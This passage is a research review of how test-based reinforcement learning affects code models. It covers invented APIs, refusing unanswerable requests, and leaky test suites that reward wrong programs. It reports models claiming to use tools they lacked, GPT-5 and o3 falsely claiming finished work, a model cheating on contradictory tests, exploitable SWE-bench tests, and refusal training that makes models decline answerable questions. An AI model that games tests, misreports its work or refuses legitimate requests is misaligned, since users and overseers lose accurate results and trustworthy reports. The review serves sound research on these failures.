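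In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the documentation for exactly the functions each task required. On NdonnxEval, the share of tasks solved rose from 12.19% to 44.79% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 34.91% to 56.21% for the much larger GLM-4-Plus. On NumbaEval, no model gained more than 4.27 points. Many of those tasks come with starter code that hints at the solution, so the larger models could solve some of them from general knowledge of graphics programming.

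Some of the remaining failures involved invented APIs. In one, a model used a function named `average`, which ndonnx does not have and the supplied documentation did not list. In a failure of a different kind, every function was real, but the model used a sum where the task needed a mean.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted invented calls directly in *To See is Not to Master*. They compared models without help, models given the documentation of the required functions, and models fine-tuned on examples of the library's use but tested without documentation. All figures are averages over three models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters.

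| Library and measure | No help | Documentation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx: library calls to APIs that do not exist | 26.27% | 1.58% | 4.32% |
| ndonnx: required APIs that the programs used | 21.12% | 46.87% | 62.15% |
| ndonnx: tasks solved in one attempt | 19.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| numba-cuda: library calls to APIs that do not exist | 8.28% | 2.38% | 3.21% |
| numba-cuda: required APIs that the programs used | 26.05% | 52.56% | 55.67% |
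| numba-cuda: tasks solved in one attempt | 11.6% | 18.7% | 27.8% |

Providing documentation eliminated most invented calls, but about 60% of attempts with ndonnx and 80% with numba-cuda still failed. A model can therefore stop inventing APIs and still write wrong solutions. With documentation, models invented few calls partly because the prompt stated that the listed functions were all the task needed.

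The fine-tuning examples came from the models themselves, in four steps:

1. The model reads the specifications of one to five functions and writes a programming task with a solution.
2. It combines two or three earlier tasks into a harder one that needs more functions.
3. The system keeps a solution only if it parses, passes tests that the model also wrote, and satisfies a language model that judges whether it does what the task asks.
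4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the solutions that remain, about 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

The share of programs that used the library rose from 95.50% to 99.35% for ndonnx and from 91.80% to 96.99% for numba-cuda, so the drop in invented calls did not come from the models avoiding the library.

The remaining rate of invented calls is lower per call than per program. If a program makes five ndonnx calls and errors are independent, the chance that at least one call is invented falls from about 78% to 20%. Errors probably cluster in practice, so the share of affected programs may be lower.

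Tests played only a limited part in this improvement. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the same number of examples without any of the three filters.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | NdonnxEval | NumbaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.37% | 16.04% |
| Unfiltered examples | 43.85% | 28.45% |
| Filtered examples | 47.99% | 35.61% |

Training on unfiltered examples accounts for over four fifths of the gain on NdonnxEval and nearly two thirds on NumbaEval. The three filters together account for the rest, so the tests alone account for at most that much. The researchers did not report how often the model trained on unfiltered examples invented APIs, so it is unclear whether filtering reduces invention in particular.

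Exposure to the library's names was not enough. When the same model was fine-tuned on the library's source code, its score fell to 19.76% on NdonnxEval and 2.41% on NumbaEval. The models seem to need examples of how to use the functions, and each new library needs its own set.

### Keeping a record of past errors

Li and colleagues used execution feedback without changing the model's weights. Their system runs each program and saves information from the run for later tasks. If the program passes, the system stores the code as an example. If it fails, a language model decides which function the program misused and writes a short guideline. For example, one guideline is to convert raw inputs with `asarray` before comparing them. The system also adds names that the model invented to a list of warnings.

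The stored notes raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 18.41 percentage points across five models, both benchmarks and three ways of searching the documentation. Unlike the error messages in RLEF, these notes carry over to other tasks.

Different models benefited from different parts of the record. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.99% of NumbaEval with the full record but only 15.88% without the stored solutions and guidelines from whole tasks. Much of its gain therefore came from similar tasks earlier in the same benchmark, and a developer whose tasks have less in common might gain less. GLM-4-Plus lost only 2.67 points without this part of the record, but 17.64 points without the notes on single functions, which are closer to knowledge of the API itself.

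### Remedies aimed at invented names

Other methods target invented names directly. Most of this work concerns invented packages, partly because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models often make up. The results below show what each method can do, but they can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different models and prompts.

| Method | Main result | Side effect or limit |
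|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers without invented packages | Invented packages as low as 2.66% for some models | Loss of coding ability |
| Adaptive unlearning | From 21.23% to 2.56% invented packages in one model, and from 27.75% to 6.13% in another | Average coding score up 1.6 points in the first model, down 4.2 in the second |
| Restricting install commands to registered names | No invented packages in those commands | 0.05 to 0.3 seconds more per answer |
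| Restricting method calls to those available in a project | 73.56% fewer hallucinated calls than with retrieved code in the prompt | Needs an analysis of the project |
| Static analysis of finished code | Could detect at most 48.5% to 77% of sampled errors, depending on the benchmark | Detects errors but does not correct them |

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the fine-tuning result from an earlier study by Joseph Spracklen and co-workers. This fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whole answers, so it changes how the model writes the rest of each answer as well as the package names.

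Adaptive unlearning is meant to avoid this. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sample answers from a model and look up each package name in a copy of the Python package registry. Training then makes the tokens in real package names more likely and those in invented names less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues.

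This avoids GRPO's credit assignment problem. Both parts of the treatment matter, since the smaller model still invented 12.06% of its packages when training only reinforced real names, and 12.42% when training only suppressed invented ones.

The test was narrow. Spracklen and colleagues chose 20 prompts because they produced many invented packages, then tested the models on 40 reworded versions. The results show that the effect persists when prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new kinds of task. They also counted the package names that the model gave when asked which packages its code needed or which would be useful, so the count would miss an invented function inside a real package.

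Liu and colleagues constrain the model's output without changing its weights. Their system detects installation commands and, while the model writes a package name in one, blocks every token that cannot lead to a name on an approved list. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B invented 11.6% of its packages without the system and none with it. The other four models also invented none with it, as the method guarantees.

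The guarantee covers only whether a name is on the list. A model that would have invented a name must now write a registered one, which may be the wrong package. If an attacker has already registered an invented name and the list includes it, the system allows it. The system also doesn't restrict import lines in the program itself.

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to method calls in Java projects. When the model is about to write a call, their system works out which methods exist at that point and allows only those names. In one example, a model was about to write `getReact`, but the class had a method called `willReact`. The table gives the average result over six models, compared with a system that adds similar code from the project to the prompt. In the pilot study, models that were only given a list of the valid methods in their prompts still hallucinated 44% of calls.

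Python code seldom declares types, so it is harder to restrict in this way. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) built similar restrictions from the documentation inside Python libraries. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, the share of Granite 3B's programs with a suspected library hallucination fell from 10.4% to 6.7%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%. For Gemma2 2B, the share with a suspected hallucination rose from 10.4% to 12.6%. The documentation was incomplete, so the restrictions could block valid code.

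The same study estimated the most that static analysis could achieve. The researchers inspected 600 failed programs with errors typical of invented library features, such as missing attributes and failed imports. They judged that a static method could plausibly detect 77.0% of the errors on DS-1000, 70.5% on ODEX and 48.5% on BigCodeBench, two other benchmarks that require libraries. Existing tools flagged the error for the right reason in only 37.6%, 4.0% and 10.0% of cases, respectively.

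On ODEX and BigCodeBench, over a third of the errors beyond reach came from requests that left the input or output unclear. Classifying errors by type alone therefore overstates how often models invent APIs. The same upper limit applies to rewards based on static checks, such as the Pylint score.

Detecting errors did not reliably lead to fixing them either. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked the model o3-mini to fix GPT-4's failed programs for DS-1000. With reports from the type checker Pyright, the share of programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Without the reports, o3-mini did slightly better: 85.3% of programs ran and 49.3% were correct.

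### The missing experiment

Whether rewarding a model for passing tests makes it invent fewer APIs remains open, because none of these experiments both used such a reward and counted invented APIs before and after training. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but their reward was based on similarity and they did not count invented APIs. Zhang and colleagues did count them, but used tests only to select examples for the model to imitate.

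The private-library benchmarks are a good starting point for an experiment because models invent many function calls for these libraries, and the full list of real functions is available. Researchers could write separate training tasks for ndonnx and compare five versions of one model.

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No further training | Gives the starting rate of invention |
| Supervised fine-tuning on programs that pass the tests | Shows what imitation achieves |
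| GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward | Shows the effect of the reward |
| GRPO with a reward for format only | Shows how much would change without any test results |
| GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and documentation in the training prompts | Shows whether the reward works better when the model can look up names |

The version with documentation matters because the plain reward would often give the model nothing to learn from. Without documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 35.42% of NdonnxEval tasks given five attempts at each. On tasks of similar difficulty, about two-thirds of five-attempt groups would contain no success and so produce no update. With documentation, the model solved 66.16%, so about two-thirds of groups would contain a success. The researchers should then test all five versions without documentation on held-out tasks, which they had kept out of training, to show what the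 training had put into the weights.

The researchers would check every import and library call, including those in code that no test reached. They would also record how often the programs used ndonnx and how many tasks the programs solved, to catch a model that merely avoids the library.

The experiment could also test whether training teaches the model new function names or helps it use the ones it already knows more reliably. Before training, the researchers would sample perhaps a hundred programs per task and note which required functions the model ever named correctly. If the model later invented functions less often only on tasks whose functions it had sometimes named, the reward would mainly have made its choices more consistent. Improvement on the other tasks would suggest that it had learned new names. The researchers should also keep some functions out of the training tasks to test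 whether any gain carries over to the rest of the library.

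## Experiments on requests that have no correct answer

Every task in the experiments described so far had a solution. When a request can't be satisfied, for instance because its requirements contradict each other, the right answer is to say so. Training on test results gives a model no practice at this, because the tasks are normally all solvable and refusing them never earns a reward. Benchmarks of solvable tasks, such as HumanEval, can't reveal the effect, because a model could stop refusing impossible requests entirely and keep the same score.

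The two main studies of this problem are *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) and *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025). The first rewarded models for correct answers to maths problems, and the second mainly for success at tasks that require external tools. Neither rewarded models for writing programs that pass tests, so both are indirect evidence about code.

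### Maths problems with missing information

Shi and colleagues started with about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a fact or making it vague. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 are written on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so many answers fit. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems were faulty, but the researchers verified all 246 problems in their test set.

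Four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the reward for each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and any other response earned 0. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

Before training, the four models already failed to refuse most unanswerable questions, with average refusal rates of at most about 20%. Ordinary training on solvable problems lowered the rates of all four, in some cases by more than 80% in relative terms. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

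The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. The reward for refusing a solvable problem was still 0. The table shows refusals on the unanswerable test set and average accuracy over five sets of solvable problems.

| Model | Refusals, solvable problems only | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, solvable problems only | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
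|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 3.6 percentage points. The largest drop on a single problem set was 10 points, on 40 problems from a 2023 competition, and it occurred in the smallest model, which had barely learned to refuse. That model refused about 90% of unanswerable problems only once they made up 30% of its training mix. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

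Refusing also carried over to factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of these, compared with 1% after ordinary training. However, the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues also didn't report how often the models refused solvable maths problems, so the lost accuracy may reflect needless refusals, weaker mathematical ability or both.

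*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested the Tülu models after each stage of training and found a similar decline. The stage with automatically checked rewards, which again did not come from running code, made the models worse at recognizing questions they should not answer.

### Tools that do not exist

Yin and colleagues wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with a particular tool, and then withheld the tool. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. Each version had 296 requests. When one request named a tool for looking up restaurant addresses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

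Another language model judged the responses. It also counted a direct answer as a hallucination, because the tested model could not have known the answer without the tool. The results therefore cover invented information as well as invented tools.

The researchers trained this model with GRPO on synthetic tasks that it could solve with the tools supplied. In one run it called tools directly, and in the other it had to reason in text first.

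| Training | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The two runs shared their data, reward and settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of requiring a reasoning step. It does not show how that step increases hallucination, because the run with reasoning also raised the reward more, by 0.23 instead of 0.06. The model may have hallucinated more because it reasoned, or because it had learned more thoroughly to call tools, which was the rewarded behaviour.

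Comparing the runs at equal reward would help separate these explanations. If the model with the reasoning step hallucinated in about 41% of no-tool cases when its reward passed 0.28, the reasoning itself would matter little. The increase without reasoning is also small, about 20 of 296 requests, and could partly be chance.

A separate test compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without further training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, turning reasoning on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the no-tool case and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool. Reasoning at answer time can therefore increase hallucination, but in the no-tool case the increase was far smaller than the 49-point gap between the two training runs.

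General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. After training with the reasoning step, its score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on a test of real tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

Training on school maths problems alone also increased tool hallucination, so the effect does not require practice with tools. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, attributes this to the reward, which gives credit for answers but never for declining. In the ablation, the run without reasoning did not show a large rise, which could mean either that the reward is only part of the explanation or that the run learned too little for the effect to appear.

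### How far the results apply to code

Rewards for passing tests create the same incentive to guess. The spread from maths training to tool use also suggests that a habit of always answering can carry over to other kinds of task. A model trained on solvable programming tasks could plausibly acquire that habit too.

A call to an invented function crashes if a test reaches it, whereas an invented assumption in a maths problem still leads to a number. But a crash on a solvable task teaches the model to find a working program, not to decline when none exists. The tool study supports this, because hallucination rose even though the training system executed the model's tool calls and calls to missing tools presumably failed. Every training task came with sufficient tools, so the model never had to learn what to do without them.

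Execution helps more after training. A programmer who runs a program with a missing function sees an error, whereas the invented restaurant address gives no such warning. However, a model can avoid the crash by writing the missing function. The judge in the tool study counted creating a tool as a hallucination, but in programming it is often a legitimate solution. It becomes hallucinated code when the function returns made-up data. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of unsatisfiable coding requests, warns that code for such requests may run and pass simple tests without matching any real library or specification. Test rewards could therefore lead models to invent code that runs instead of code that crashes.

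An agent that controls its own environment could also respond to a failed import by creating a dummy package with the right name. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studies agents that set up software projects, including some that are impossible to set up. Any success the agents report on the impossible projects must come from an unintended shortcut.

Agents that can run code don't always use that ability to check whether a task makes sense. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that someone had already fixed. The agents proposed unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped, but they then sometimes left partly fixed bugs alone. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes agents that keep trying when, for example, the folder they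 must edit is read-only. It notes that such agents are trained partly with rewards for passing tests, but a benchmark of trained agents cannot show which part of their training made them persist.

### Rewarding a justified refusal

The evidence closest to code comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5. During training, OpenAI gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle it could not remove, such as missing network access, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. On a test of such tasks, 17% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, for instance by claiming work it had not done, compared with 47% for the older model o3. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment. Later models still vary widely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which used impossible coding tasks with a contradictory test, two Claude 5.5 models reported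 the contradiction in 238 of 240 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120.

Researchers who train models to use tools have built refusal into the reward or the tasks. When no tool is needed, *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the model makes no call and 0 otherwise. *ASTRA* (2026) adds irrelevant tools to the training tasks, and its comparisons indicate that models need them to learn which tools not to use. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also reward a model for explaining what information is missing. Such a reward would suit code, where a useful refusal names the function that doesn't exist and a program can check the claim against the library.

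A refusal can also earn a small reward on every task. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Attempting a task then earns a higher average reward than refusing only if the chance of success exceeds 10%. A quarter of the maths problems were unanswerable.

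Such a small reward can still have a strong effect because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A single refusal among seven failures gets the same advantage whether its reward is 0.1 or 1. This may help explain why one of the models learned to refuse before its accuracy improved much. On rare programming tasks, even a small reward for refusing could teach a model to refuse, just as a penalty for failure could.

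Rewarding caution too heavily also causes errors. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether Python functions were correct. A model earned a fixed reward b for answering "correct", with no check, or r for answering "buggy" if it supplied an input on which the function failed when the system ran it. If a supplied input exposes a failure with probability p, reporting bugs earns more on average when p × r exceeds b. No run above this threshold ended with the model calling nearly all buggy programs correct. But when p × r was three times b, two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs.

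Models can also avoid errors by leaving out information. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B only for long answers without unsupported claims. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but coverage of the required information fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. A reward that also counted coverage and relevance raised both measures above their starting values, with 27.3% of answers fully supported and coverage at 49.9%. A coding model could similarly avoid failure by delivering less than the user asked for, unless the tests check for the missing parts.

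### Why estimates of the cost differ

Yin and colleagues tried to fix their model with direct preference optimization, using training pairs that favoured an honest refusal when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was available. This reduced hallucination but also removed almost half of the task reward gained in reinforcement learning. Instructing the model not to use missing tools lowered the hallucination rate in the no-tool case only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

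Later work found methods that need fewer resources. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, made ten updates to Qwen3-4B using a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate missing. They trained the model to match the word choices of a frozen copy of itself that was prompted to abstain from unanswerable questions. This required no correct answers or refusal labels. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports more refusals with nearly unchanged accuracy.

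*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It tested models that had to answer from retrieved documents and their own knowledge. After being fine-tuned to abstain, two of the models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions.

| Remedy and model | Effect on unanswerable requests | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B (Shi and colleagues) | Refusals from 1% to 73% | Accuracy from 52.8% to 50.0% |
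| Preference training, Qwen2.5-7B after tool training (Yin and colleagues) | Hallucinations from 90.2% to 55.8% | Task reward from 0.45 to 0.34 |
| Refusal reward of 0.1, Qwen3-4B (Wang and colleagues) | Refusals from 5.5% to 78.1% | AIME 2024 maths score from 62.5% to 55.0% |
| Ten updates on one problem, Qwen3-4B (Li and Gu) | Correct abstentions from 47.0% to 86.1% | Accuracy from 90.6% to 87.1% |
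| Fine-tuning to abstain, 3B model (*DeclineCraft*) | Correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3% | Accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7% |

The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues concludes that refusal training does not harm performance on other tasks, although Qwen3-4B's maths scores fell in the version shown. Their other model, MiMo-7B, improved from 49.2% to 66.6% on the same competition. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's scores fell because their data were worse than the data used in its original training. The training also included factual questions and long answers, so the refusal reward may not have caused either change.

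Much of the disagreement probably arises because the tasks require models to recognize different things. A model can tell from the question alone that a maths problem is missing a fact. Li and Gu found that Qwen3-4B often noticed such gaps in its reasoning, yet answered anyway in over 40% of those cases. Adding the instruction to abstain, without any training, raised correct abstentions to 74.8%. So their training mostly had to teach the model to act on gaps it could already detect. In *DeclineCraft*, the model must judge whether the documents and its own memory are enough. After fine-tuning, the 3B model refused 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which it had answered correctly before.

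The training mix also matters. Shi and colleagues still rewarded correct answers on nine tenths of the problems in one of their mixes, which limited what a model could gain by refusing everything. The preference training came after the tool training and no longer rewarded success at whole tasks.

A remedy can look more reliable than it is when the test prompts instruct the model to admit ignorance. When Wang and colleagues removed that instruction from their test prompts, refusals fell to zero, even though half of the training prompts in that experiment had also lacked it. Li and Gu's model refused without the instruction because they had trained it to behave as if the instruction were there.

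Contradictory requirements in a programming request resemble missing facts in a maths problem, so training a model to point them out may have few drawbacks. Detecting a request for a nonexistent function in a small library is harder, because it depends on knowledge of the library's contents. A model trained on few examples of the library may refuse requests for real functions as readily as for invented ones. If the prompt included the library's full list of functions, the model could check the list instead of relying on memory.

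## Experiments on wrong solutions that pass the tests

A model that always answers will sometimes write a wrong program that passes the tests, and that program receives the same reward as a correct one. The harm depends on how many wrong programs pass and on whether the same mistakes pass every time.

### How often tests accept wrong programs

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems from the programming sites AtCoder and Codeforces. They used the sites' official tests to determine which programs were correct, then ran the programs on the tests in TACO and on HardTests, a collection of tests they had generated. They also checked programs that people had submitted for 800 Codeforces problems.

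The table gives precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. The easiest problems are at level 1 of a seven-level scale, and the hardest are at level 4 or above.

| Source of the programs | Easiest, TACO | Easiest, HardTests | Hardest, TACO | Hardest, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96.41% | 95.17% | 17.83% | 55.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 92.75% | 93.09% | 34.07% | 59.68% |
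| GPT-4o | 99.81% | 99.22% | 63.31% | 82.37% |
| People | 96.28% | 93.29% | 62.23% | 64.16% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. Even among its programs that passed the HardTests tests, more than two in five were wrong.

Precision depends on the model as well as on the tests. Suppose a test suite accepts 90% of correct programs and 2% of wrong ones. If half of a model's programs are correct, 98% of the accepted programs are correct. If only one program in 200 is correct, precision falls to 18%. Rewards are therefore most likely to go mainly to wrong programs on tasks that the model rarely solves.

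Models also make mistakes that small tests tend to miss. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0% exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of people's. In one problem, a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A slow program that walks each path separately finishes in time on a random tree, because the paths are short. It runs out of time on a large tree that forms a single chain, but it passes if the tests don't include such a tree.

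Tests for short tasks also miss some wrong solutions. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a small untrained model and found that 15.3% of those that passed MBPP's original tests failed the additional tests in MBPP+.

Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 audit by Rajan of tests for repairs to real software. An automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests. With one attempt, it succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and with repeated attempts it succeeded on 28.5%. These figures show how many tasks have exploitable tests, not how often an ordinary model writes such a patch.

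### Random errors in the reward

Two rates describe a test suite's errors. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Their difference is known as Youden's index:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

With a pass-or-fail reward, J is also the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong programs. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so in a large group a correct program's advantage is on average J/σ higher than a wrong program's. The suite in the example above has a J of 0.88, close to the maximum of 1, even when only 18% of the programs it accepts are correct.

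Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this means for training. In their simplest case, a model writes a wrong program with probability w and a correct one otherwise. With a learning rate η, w changes at each step by about

−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong programs become rarer, and errors in the tests only slow this decline. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. If J is negative, wrong programs come to dominate.

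To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
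| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results went in the predicted direction in every case. The runs were too short to show whether training with errors eventually reaches the same accuracy as training without them.

Accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting correct ones at the same J. The GRPO formula suggests one reason. In a group of eight, with about 13% of attempts correct, a correct program's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by about 0.75 if the tests' only error is rejecting some correct programs, and by about 0.60 if their only error is accepting some wrong ones. Rewards are rarer when the tests reject correct programs, so GRPO gives each rewarded program a larger advantage.

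J does not fully predict how training will go, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. Flipping 30% gives a J of 0.4, at which the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

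### Errors that repeat

Real test suites make systematic errors. A suite that is missing an edge case accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error never averages out.

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 20% contain a mistake that no test detects, and 70% fail. The suite accepts 20 of every 90 wrong programs, so J is about 0.78. Programs with the undetected mistake always earn the full reward, as correct ones do, so training can remove the failing 70% but doesn't favor correct programs over those with the mistake. If both grow in proportion, the model ends up correct a third of the time. All its remaining wrong programs then pass, so J falls to zero and learning stops. If the suite instead accepted wrong programs at random at the same initial rate, every kind of wrong program would earn less on average than a correct one, and training would gradually remove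 them all.

Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of correct answer earn equal rewards, GRPO tends to favour the one that was most common at the start. By the same logic, a mistake that the tests miss could displace the correct solution if it starts out twice as common.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeated checker errors in controlled arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time. The harm depended on how easily the model could find the wrongly accepted answer and how reliably the checker rewarded it, rather than on the overall error rate.

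### Weak and stronger tests compared

Those errors were artificial. Zhang instead studied the errors that come with MBPP's own tests. Two sets of training runs used the same 250 MBPP tasks, the same GRPO settings and the same amount of computing, and differed only in the tests that determined the reward:

- The weak suite was MBPP's original one, with about three tests per task.
- The stronger suite consisted of the additional tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task, without the original ones.

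The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps for each suite. Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and used the additional tests to score every model's programs on 128 held-out tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. Zhang chose the main comparisons before collecting the data.

The weak tests inflated the average training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On the held-out tasks, the models trained with stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 90% interval was −0.42 to 0.74 points, so the harm from weak tests was probably below 1.5 points, the limit Zhang had set in advance for a negligible effect.

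Training with either suite raised the pass rate by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, so the 0.7-point loss that the interval still allows would be about a quarter of the improvement or more. The experiment rules out a large loss, but it does not show that the weak tests were harmless.

A program can fail the additional tests without being wrong, so Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that had passed the weak suite and failed the stronger one. About 48% had real bugs, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a test that rejected correct code, an input that the task did not allow, or a time limit. The first version of the audit put the share with real bugs at 69%, but this fell as Zhang identified more faulty tests. In the repeat experiments, the share was 45% for DeepSeek-Coder and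 63% for Llama, although the Llama figure was checked the least.

The audit did not count invented APIs, which accepted programs may still contain in untested code.

Training did not make the models better at finding gaps in the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger suite stayed level for Qwen and Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder. Runs of 800 steps with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama showed no increase either, though a moderate rise could have gone undetected in the Llama runs. Zhang also found no signs of test gaming among the accepted programs. In one task with many false positives, all 55 programs with real bugs were different from one another.

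The models already made most of the same mistakes before training. Zhang compared 11 types of common mistakes and found that nine were at least as frequent among accepted programs before training as after it. Training with the weak suite seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more frequent. However, in 12% of the groups of programs with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stronger suite, so the whole positive update went to failing programs.

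### Why other experiments found more harm

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, reached a different conclusion. They trained reasoning models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on competition problems with carefully selected tests. In one comparison, they added problems whose tests let some incorrect programs pass, and accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly partway through training.

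Chen and colleagues show the drop only in a graph, and the added problems changed the training tasks as well as the tests. They suspect that the model learned to ignore edge cases or write slow brute-force programs, but they did not analyse its errors to confirm this.

In a cleaner comparison, He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on the same set of about 5,000 competition problems with either TACO's tests or their own, then evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

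| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| GRPO with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| GRPO with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

With one attempt, the model trained on the weaker tests scored slightly lower than before training. The two trained models differ by only 2.5 points, or two to three problems, with one attempt, but by eight problems with ten. Wrong programs that pass may not be the only cause of the difference, because TACO's tests also rejected 21% of correct programs in the measurements on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 8% for HardTests.

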